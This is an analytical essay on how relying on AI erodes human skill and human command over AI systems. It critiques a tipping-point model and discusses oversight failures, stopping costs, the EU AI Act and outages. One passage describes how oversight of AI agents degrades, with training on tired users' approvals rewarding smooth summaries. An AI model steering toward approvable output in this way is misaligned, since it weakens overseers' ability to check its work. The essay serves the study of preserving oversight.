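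## A mathematical model of irreversible skill loss

Studies of skill loss so far cover hours, weeks or months, so they can't show where decades of relying on AI would lead. A mathematical model can at least show what would follow from certain assumptions. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) propose a model in which AI slightly below the level of a human expert causes a sudden and practically irreversible collapse of human skill. Their equations do contain a tipping point, but the collapse is much easier to reverse than they suggest, provided something makes people stop delegating.

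### The two equations

The model describes a society with two numbers between 0 and 1. H is human capability, meaning how well people can do a set of tasks without AI, and D is the share of those tasks they delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (1 − D) means people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. The factor (H + ε) means skilled people learn faster, since new skills build on old ones. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets a society with no skill left begin again through education or training. The factor (1 − H) slows learning near mastery.

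The term after the minus sign is forgetting. People lose skill at a rate β, in proportion to how much they have and how much they delegate. In the main simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. If H is 0.8 and people delegate a tenth of their tasks, learning adds about 0.007 per time step and forgetting removes 0.002, so skill grows. If they delegate half, learning adds 0.004 and forgetting removes 0.012, so skill shrinks.

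Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄]

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy each other, and δ sets how strongly they do so. D̄ is the average share that people delegate.

Since γ and δ are both 0.5, delegation falls only when people's lead over the AI is larger than the share of tasks that others delegate. Suppose nurses have a capability of 0.95, the AI has 0.85, and the average nurse delegates 20% of cases. The nurses' lead is 0.10, which is smaller than 0.20, so they keep delegating more even though the AI is less capable than they are.

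### Two end states

As long as K is below 1, society drifts towards one of two stable states. In the self-reliant state, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). They have little reason to delegate, so they keep practising and stay skilled. In the dependent state, people have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Without skill they have every reason to keep delegating, so they never get the practice that would rebuild it.

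With the parameters above and K at 0.85, the equations have an unstable balance point on the boundary between the two outcomes, at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. A society with less skill and more delegation than that becomes dependent, while one with more skill and less delegation moves towards self-reliance. As AI improves, the balance point moves towards the self-reliant corner and reaches it at K = 1. From then on, even a tiny amount of delegation grows, and Park and colleagues call full dependency "inevitable regardless of initial conditions".

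The ridge exists only because people adjust how much they delegate. If D stayed fixed, H would settle at the same level wherever it started. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove the same result for a similar model without copying, in which people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. The danger in both models is a feedback loop in which delegating more reduces people's skill, which leads them to delegate still more.

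### The simulated threshold

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people, with some random variation, for 200 time steps. They repeated this 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time.

| AI capability K | Average human capability H at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

H falls most steeply at about K = 0.85, where raising K by 0.01 lowers H by about 0.12. The paper's title refers to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both the prey and its predators. In this model, better AI is the richer resource, and it destabilises human skill.

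When Park and colleagues varied the other parameters, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. But their simulated people always start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. The equations put that starting point on the dependent side of the ridge when K is 0.85, whereas people who started at 0.95 and delegated 5% would stay self-reliant with the same AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, every combination of initial skill and delegation has its own critical level of AI. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on the chosen starting point as much as on the AI.

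To compare real systems with the threshold, Park and colleagues divide an AI's score on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the score of human experts, and cap the result at 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. Park and colleagues call these values upper bounds, because tests may overstate what AI can do at work. Taken at face value, the values mean that AI passed the threshold years ago. That doesn't refute the model, because a time step in the simulation could be a week or a year, but for the same reason the model gives no date by which to expect a collapse.

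### AI failures and practice days

Occasional AI failures preserve skill in the simulation because they force people to do the work themselves. With K at 0.90, H ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.16 if it fails 5% of the time, and 0.346 if it fails 25% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. The direction of the effect is plausible, and Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation.

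The size of the effect is doubtful, because the paper's supplement describes another run, also at K = 0.90, in which failures 5% of the time leave H near 0.35, more than twice the figure in the main results. The model also leaves out the harm that failures cause. An AI that was down a quarter of the time would do a lot of harm in a clinic, and planned practice could preserve skill without unexpected failures.

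Park and colleagues simulated planned practice too, again with K at 0.90 and with background failures 5% of the time.

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | H at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's summary says the 20% rule, roughly one day a week without AI, preserves "92% more capability". But that means 92% more than 0.159, and people who started at 0.8 still lost over 60% of their skill, ending at 0.305. Of these policies, only the 40% rule takes H above 0.5, Park and colleagues' threshold for resilience.

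The equations predict an even worse result than the simulation for one practice day a week. To keep more than a trace of skill, people must do more than β/(α + β) of the tasks themselves, which is 37.5% with these parameters. If they did 20% and the AI did everything else, H would settle below 0.01. The simulation's result is better presumably because it assumes that AI can handle only about 70% of tasks, so people also get practice on the rest. A fixed practice day would preserve less skill as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

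### How long recovery takes

Park and colleagues argue that a society at H = 0 is practically stuck even if it gives up AI completely. They give the timescale for recovery as 1/(αε). With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.05, that is 2,000 time steps, which they say is how long H would take to reach one half.

This is a mistake, and it can be checked by hand. With delegation held at zero, the forgetting term vanishes and the first equation becomes

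dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Separating the variables and integrating from H = 0 to H = ½ gives

time to reach one half = ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

For ε = 0.01, the time to recover to one half is ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α. For α = 0.05, that is 92 time steps instead of 2,000.

The longer estimate assumes that learning stays at its initial rate of αε, but it speeds up as people regain skill, and growth is close to exponential at first. The recovery time therefore depends much less on ε than the paper's timescale implies. If ε were ten times smaller, 1/(αε) would be ten times longer, but the actual time to reach one half would rise only from 4.6/α to 6.9/α.

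Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a simulated recovery time of 77.8 steps for ε = 0.01. The equation gives almost exactly the same result if H starts at 0.01 rather than 0. Their simulation therefore contradicts both the figure of 2,000 steps and their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. If ten years of complete delegation reduced H from 0.8 to 0.01 and people then stopped delegating, H would return to 0.8 in about seven years with their values of α and β.

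Whether 4.6/α is a long time depends on α, which nobody has measured for a whole society. But in the model, a society at H = 0 is in the same position as a class of beginners, so a beginner also takes 4.6/α to reach half of full skill. If new nurses need six months of training to reach that level, a clinic that has lost the skill also needs about six months, as long as it can find somebody to teach its staff.

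The obstacle to recovery is keeping delegation at zero. People at H = 0 are worse than almost any AI, so they delegate if they are free to choose. In the model, copying alone would keep them delegating even to a machine with K = 0, which is absurd but shows how little in the equations lowers D. Something outside the model has to lower it, such as a law, a long outage, a price rise or an employer who insists on practice. The model therefore supports a trap that people could leave fairly quickly but have no immediate reason to leave. The clinic's director could retrain the nurses in months, but would have to accept longer queues and more mistakes in the meantime.

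### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from four studies, including the Turkish mathematics trial and the Polish colonoscopy study discussed earlier. They calculated each rate from a single decline over a single period. In the colonoscopy study, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 per week.

Any decline would give some value of β, so these fits could not have failed, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. A single decline also can't show whether skill would keep falling. At a constant 0.02 per week, the doctors would lose about 65% of their skill in a year, but if the decline came from a bad habit acquired in the first month, they might lose no more. Some of the inputs were not measured losses of skill. The Turkish students learned less than a comparison group, and the aviation figure is the share of pilots who failed a task,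 which the paper converts into an equal percentage loss of skill.

The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters.

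The period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, and using the internet is not the same as delegating schoolwork. Internet adoption also rose alongside many other changes in children's lives, and Park and colleagues concede that the data can't establish a cause.

The comparison with simpler models is also less favourable than it looks. Straight lines fitted to each country account for 98.1% of the variation, and exponential curves for 96.1%. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has fewer parameters, and they compare the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. Their model scores 521, compared with 541 for the lines and 547 for the curves, where lower is better. But three shared parameters can't produce a starting score for Finland far above Indonesia's, so the model presumably takes each country's first score as given. The BIC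 penalises the rival models for estimating their starting points. If it also penalised Park and colleagues' model for 15 starting points, that model's score would rise by about 69 to 590, the worst of the three.

Newer scores don't settle whether the model is right. Reading and mathematics scores fell sharply across the OECD in PISA 2025, the first round since chatbots became common. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, notes that the OECD's announcement mentions socio-economic factors and digital distraction as well as AI. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) adds the shortage of teachers. Both the model and a straight line through the earlier scores would predict a further fall.

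Even with better data, a single number would describe a society poorly. An average capability of 0.01 could mean that everyone has almost forgotten a skill, or that one person in a hundred has mastered it and the rest know nothing. Those two societies would recover very differently, because only the second has masters who can teach. Books, recordings and training schools also preserve skills that few people currently practise. The model represents all of this with ε alone. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε high, which is sensible advice whether or not the threshold exists.

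They also tried a version with two skills to test the argument that people freed from one task can get better at another. Total capability rose slightly when AI could do only one of the tasks and people spent all the time they saved on the other. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed.

### Chess

Chess is a counterexample to the claim that full dependency is inevitable once AI matches the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player, but millions of people still play chess and grandmasters have kept their skill.

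One reason is that tournament rules forbid players to consult a computer during a game, so they delegate almost nothing in those games. The rule survives because spectators and players care about who finds the move. Another reason is that players learn by studying with chess programs, whereas people in Park and colleagues' model learn nothing from tasks the AI does. When Huang and Vishnoi added this kind of learning to their model, the low-skill end state remained, but people in it kept some skill.

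Chess is a counterexample to the claim that dependency is inevitable whatever people do. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because hospitals and software companies mostly care about getting the right answer, regardless of who finds it. Correspondence chess is a closer comparison, since its international federation allows computer help and top players rely on it heavily. It would be useful to know whether those players have become worse at unaided chess than tournament players who started out equally strong.

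Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who gains from AI at first will eventually do worse than if they had never used it. This result depends on their model's assumption that anyone who practises long enough approaches perfection, and so overtakes any AI that falls short of it. Chess players cannot overtake the best programs, however much they practise. Where AI is permanently better than people, delegating can keep producing better work even while skill declines. The remaining reasons to practise are to cope with outages, to oversee the AI, or to keep a skill that is valuable in itself.

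### Telling a tipping point from gradual decline

A model can also produce a gradual decline or an improvement. Jolakoski and colleagues model two abilities that support each other, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. AI can strengthen or weaken each ability and each link between them. In one example, AI weakens reasoning directly but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the helpful effect is more than 1.89 times the harmful one (each measured relative to its normal strength), both abilities end up higher than without AI.

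The model by Jolakoski and colleagues has a tipping point only under severe conditions. If AI affects only the link from reasoning to knowledge, a tipping point requires a maximum effect above 123% of the link's normal strength, which means reasoning would eventually start to reduce knowledge. With a maximum effect of 50%, knowledge settles about 7% lower at roughly the AI capability of 2025, and no collapse follows as AI improves. They chose these effects to explore possibilities and did not estimate them from data, so the model can't show that a tipping point is unlikely. It does show that the collapse in Park and colleagues' model depends on particular assumptions and is not a general consequence of AI replacing practice.

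Near a tipping point, people should take longer to recover from small setbacks. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, the recovery time rises from 28 years to 431 years as the tipping point approaches. Slower recovery isn't much use as a warning sign for a whole society because it takes a generation to observe, but it might work for a narrow skill that people normally regain in weeks.

A steep fall in skill as AI improves would be suggestive, but a gradual process can also have a steep stretch. It would be stronger evidence if similar people with the same AI ended up far apart because of small differences at the start. Huang and Vishnoi describe a test for this in which researchers record how many tasks each person delegates, give people randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and measure how well the AI does by itself. The researchers could then estimate where the boundary lies and check whether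 people on opposite sides of it drift apart.

Park and colleagues propose taking the AI away and seeing whether skill returns. This test alone can't distinguish a tipping point from a single end state, because skill also returns in their model once D is zero. Giving the AI back afterwards would be more informative. A school could have half its students work without AI for a term, then give everyone the same access and test them all unaided a year later. The two groups' scores should converge if there is a single end state, but the gap should last or grow if there is a tipping point and the term of practice carried some students across it.

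## How dependence weakens human command over a system

The clinic's director has *formal authority* over the triage tool, meaning the legal or organisational right to overrule or stop it. If the director decides that the tool is doing more harm than good, nobody can forbid switching it off. The director keeps this right even if it goes unused for years and every nurse who can triage by hand leaves.

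*Effective command* can fade. It has four parts:

1. knowing what the system is doing
2. judging whether it is right
3. intervening in time
4. bearing the cost of stopping it.

People can lose command of an AI system by losing either the ability to tell when it is wrong or the ability to work without it. A clinic director who knows that the system's scores are wrong but can't run the clinic without them is in much the same position as one who never finds out.

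People can hand over a lot of work without losing command of it. A hospital that outsources all its laundry can still inspect the sheets and change suppliers within weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a whole society that delegates to AI may still be in charge if it keeps effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

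### Knowing and judging

People lose track of what a system is doing when it becomes their main source of information about its own work. By the clinic's third year, the nurses work from the tool's ranked list of patients. If the tool began to rank elderly patients too low, the list would look as orderly as before, and the evidence would turn up days later at a hospital across town.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, are even harder to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to keep up with: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, what it sends to them, and its exchanges with other software. All of this arrives faster than anyone can read it. The user mostly sees requests for permission, and after enough of them people stop paying close attention to what they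 approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is Bainbridge's point about lost practice applied to people who oversee agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

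In their position paper, Margondai and colleagues offer the loop as a possibility and don't measure it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is as mixed as it was for doctors and students. One study they rely on recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without AI. They call it suggestive at most, because it had 54 participants and other researchers have published criticism of its analysis. But the argument about attention doesn't depend on any loss of skill, because an expert who has just approved two hundred harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

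A supervisor who sees everything must still be able to tell a bad decision from a good one. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gathers evidence that public officials often can't. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

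Green also describes a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the score's errors. One likely reason is that they also had information about the families from other sources. If so, the clinic's nurses need to keep looking at patients even when their judgment is no better than the tool's, because otherwise they have nothing to compare a score with.

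### Intervening in time

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which cars on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

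The late handover was probably not the main problem, although Hoffmann is right that nobody can take over a car in that time. In the crashes where NHTSA had video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 240 metres in eight seconds and about 30 in one. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all of them had their hands on the wheel. They had the time and authority to brake, but apparently they were no longer watching the road closely enough to know that they should.

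NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a larger review, found the same pattern. It covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

NHTSA partly blamed Autopilot's design. The system resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, and its automatic steering switched off if the driver succeeded. The competing systems NHTSA tested paused when a driver steered and then resumed by themselves, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved. The drivers who crashed had met Autopilot's criteria for paying attention.

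These figures can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving by hand, because they leave out the occasions when an attentive driver prevented a crash, and NHTSA notes that gaps in Tesla's data make the true crash rate uncertain. They are still good evidence of how supervision fails.

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 and updated the software to keep drivers more engaged. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This count doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

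On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

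Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

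The Patriot's software followed fixed rules, so few people would call it AI today. Trust was only one of several causes. The board of inquiry also blamed the broad criteria for classifying missiles and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal. The crew always had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked time and a source of information other than the computer they were supposed to be checking.

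### The cost of stopping

People may know that something is wrong and have plenty of time, yet carry on because stopping is too expensive. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to schedule operations, and its managers suspect a fault that makes the system postpone urgent ones. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, L the loss from carrying on if it is, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on loses p × L on average, so the managers should stop when

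p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If L is $20 million and C is $1 million, the managers should stop whenever they think the fault is more than 5% likely. Over the next few years, the staff who could schedule by hand leave and the old software expires. Stopping would now mean cancelling most operations for a week, which raises C to $10 million. The managers should then stop only if they think the fault is more than 50% likely, although neither the system nor anyone's authority has changed.

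| Chance that the fault is real | Expected loss from carrying on | If stopping costs $1 million | If stopping costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 million | Carry on | Carry on |
| 10% | $2 million | Stop | Carry on |
| 30% | $6 million | Stop | Carry on |
| 60% | $12 million | Stop | Stop |

Managers who carry on at 30% are making the right decision, given what stopping would cost. They need not be careless or suffer from automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical of the system would not change their decision. The mistake was letting the fallback decay. At 30%, the group could once have stopped for $1 million, but it now faces an expected loss of $6 million. If a suspicion like this comes up about once in ten years, the fallback was worth about $500,000 a year for this purpose alone.

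If the cost of stopping the system (C) grows larger than the loss from running it while faulty (L), no amount of evidence of a fault is enough to make the managers stop it. With a stopping cost of $25 million, they would keep running a system they knew to be faulty.

The other parts of command affect the same calculation. People who understand the system and can judge its work will estimate p more accurately. Acting late reduces the loss they can still prevent. If half of the $20 million is already gone when the managers meet, the threshold doubles, from 5% to 10% with the old fallback and from 50% to 100% without it.

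The calculation is simpler than real decisions, since managers can often stop part of a system or add checks instead of shutting it down. It also assumes that the same people bear both costs. Suppose the managers' budget pays all of C but only a quarter of L, and patients and insurers bear the rest. The managers would then wait until they were 20% sure before shutting the system down, even with the good fallback, and without the fallback they would never shut it down.

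NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids or overdosing, shows how human command can weaken when the consequences of a decision fall on different people. Its provider emphasises that the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them, so doctors keep the authority to disagree. But as Hoffmann describes, many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs. In some states the police can search its data without a warrant to prosecute doctors and pharmacists.

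A doctor may therefore risk their licence by overruling a high score, but probably risks much less by following it and leaving a patient in pain. Hoffmann reports that frightened prescribers rely heavily on the scores, and that people with chronic pain or several severe illnesses have struggled to get medication they need.

These doctors need not have lost any skill. A doctor may know the patient well, correctly judge that the score is wrong, and have enough time to say so. A better explanation of the score would help that doctor little, but legal protection for prescribers who record a good reason for disagreeing might help a lot. It is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the scores, because guidelines and prosecutors have also pressed American doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. Some of the doctors' caution has presumably also prevented addiction.

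### Laws that put a human in charge

Many laws respond to the risks of AI by requiring a human to be involved. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found three approaches.

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can comply by adding someone who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Officials often have discretion already and tend to use it badly |
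| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Green also argues that such policies can do harm, because they make a poor algorithm look safe and shift blame to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detectives for choosing to put such a system into use. The detectives also share some blame, because they had good reason to look for other evidence when using a tool with that record.

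Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

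Green's evidence concerns people who check individual decisions, and it predates today's language models. It is less informative about whether an agency could withdraw a whole system. Green's alternative addresses that question. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. The timing helps because an agency can turn down an algorithm most easily before its staff and procedures depend on it.

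The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk AI system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
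- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 covers knowing, judging and intervening reasonably well, although being aware of automation bias is far from enough to resist it. It does not address the harm that stopping a system could cause. A "safe state" is a condition of the machine, so a clinic could have an excellent stop button but no nurse who can triage when someone presses it. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but people competent to oversee the tool may not be able to do its work themselves. However, Article 14 is only one layer of protection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is aimed especially at risks that persist after the Act's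 other requirements are applied, including those on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep an old system for years without meeting Article 14, while becoming more dependent on that system. The regulation also weakened organisations' duty to train staff. They once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

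### How automation can improve command

Automation can also strengthen command by giving people better information and more time. In most of the sixteen Autopilot crashes, a collision warning sounded just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking intervened. Such a warning adds to the driver's command of the car if the driver is still driving. Autopilot weakened that command by taking over the driving, which had kept drivers attentive.

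Better information is especially valuable to an organisation that has lost its fallback. Suppose the hospital managers think a fault is 20% likely, and a monitoring tool could show for certain whether it is real. If stopping costs $10 million because they have no fallback, they would carry on without the tool and lose $4 million on average. With the tool they would stop only when the fault is real, which costs $2 million on average, so the tool saves $2 million. If they have a fallback and stopping costs $1 million, they would simply stop without the tool, and having it saves $800,000 on average. Good monitoring can therefore partly make up for a lost fallback, but managers without one still have to spend $10 million when the fault is real.

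Military commanders hope for similar gains. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports supporters' argument that AI in command systems can analyse battlefield data quickly, find patterns that human analysts miss, and perhaps reduce casualties. Garcia worries that this speed will leave less time for judgment, because each side has to keep up with the other.

Both could be right, depending on whether the people making decisions keep the time that AI saves. Suppose a commander has an hour to respond to a threat and the analysis takes 40 minutes, which leaves 20 to think. If AI cuts the analysis to five minutes, the commander has 55 minutes to think. But if the enemy's AI also cuts the deadline to ten minutes, only five are left. A hospital has no enemy shortening its deadlines, so its staff are more likely to keep the time saved, unless managers give each person more decisions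 to approve.

Margondai and colleagues argue that as AI improves, people should move from doing the work to specifying and verifying it. This is probably the right direction where AI does the work better, as long as people still get enough practice to check it.

### Fallbacks, drills and standards

A fallback keeps the cost of stopping low only if it works. Managers who haven't used theirs for five years may believe that stopping would cost $1 million when it would cost $10 million. They can find out by running a shutdown drill. The clinic could switch the tool off for two hours each month, triage on paper, and record how long patients wait, which steps fail and who has forgotten the protocol.

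Drills can also delay or harm patients. The clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the tool running out of the nurses' sight and having a supervisor step in if it flags an urgent patient whom they have put at the back of the queue. However, this tests only the nurses. Only a full shutdown would reveal that the booking software can't register a patient without a score. Drills held on quiet mornings and announced in advance will also make the fallback look better than it is.

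The practical argument for drills is good, but there is little direct evidence about how well they preserve command over AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotating staff between assisted and unassisted tasks, but they don't test either practice.

**Staffing rules** are easier to enforce. A regulator could require at least two people on each shift who can do the work by hand, and an inspector could check the rota in minutes. But a rota shows only who is present, not what they can do, so the rule would also need to test staff regularly without the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an AI system's work should not benefit from the approval, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

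Requiring a second person to check a match may add less protection than it seems to. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. But in the English-test case, two reviewers had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they still invalidated more than half the tests. Two people who check the same thing in the same way can easily make the same mistake. The EU rule also allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers a second check disproportionate. The Detroit arrest and the visa cancellations took place in these settings.

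**Measurable standards** would test whether oversight works instead of whether someone is assigned to it. But bad measures are easy to pick. Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel is one, and the number of times people overrule a system is another. Green describes official guidance that treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But if a system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and a regulator expects staff to overrule it in 500, they would have to reject at least 400 right answers.

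More useful measures would follow the parts of command.

| Part of command | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Time until someone reports a planted fault | Staff may watch more closely during a test |
| Judging | Shares of planted errors caught and of right answers overruled | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Intervening in time | Time from the decision to stop until work continues safely | A drill on a quiet day is easier than an emergency |
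| Bearing the cost | Work lost and harm done during a day without the system | One day does not show what a month would cost |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. If approvals stay just as frequent while reviews get shorter, or if difficult cases take no longer than easy ones, people may have stopped checking. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a review open without working on it.

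The stopping calculation can also set a limit on how much stopping should cost. Suppose the hospital group wants to be able to stop the scheduling system whenever a $20 million fault is more than 10% likely. Stopping must then cost no more than $2 million. If a drill shows that it would cost $6 million, the managers have good reason to carry on until a fault is 30% likely, even if the safety policy sets the threshold at 10%.

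## Outages and shared suppliers

If an organisation relies on a system too heavily to stop using it when it is faulty, an outage will also disrupt its work, and its managers can't choose when that happens. If the servers behind the clinic's triage tool go down on a Monday morning, patients will have to wait, however accurate the tool's scores have been, because the clinic has reorganised its work around the tool and has not maintained its fallback.

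Delays usually continue after an outage ends. Suppose 20 patients arrive each hour at a clinic that can triage 24 an hour with an AI tool. If the tool is down for two hours and the nurses have no other way to triage, 40 people are waiting when it comes back. The clinic can handle only four more patients an hour than arrive, so it needs another ten hours to clear the queue and will probably close for the night before then. If the nurses could triage 15 patients an hour by hand during the outage, the queue would reach only ten and clear in two and a half hours.

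Spare capacity matters as much as the fallback. If the clinic can handle 24 patients an hour but gets only 20, a manager may cut staff until it can handle only 21. The same outage without a fallback would then leave a queue that takes 40 hours to clear.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, three of the best-known AI services had overlapping outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The table gives Pacific times, mostly from company statements and status pages that WIRED collected.

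| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17 or 9:55 | A routing error |

OpenAI has two end times because it fixed the routing error at about 8:17 but, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), did not declare the problem resolved until 9:55. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for between 34 and 93 minutes.

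Even then, many people could still use the services. OpenAI said the error had shut out "some users", although Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received more than 37,000 reports about ChatGPT at around 8:00, according to The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. Anthropic's status updates, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), listed its most capable models and a few older ones as affected. All but two of these had recovered by 8:25. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have had only brief trouble, so the easiest fallback for many customers was a less capable model from the same supplier.

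Switching to a rival was less reliable, because the rival could fail too. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records that Duke University's computing office announced a problem with OpenAI's services at 8:11 Pacific time and added Claude to the notice 18 minutes later. News coverage described interrupted work but no injuries. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped.

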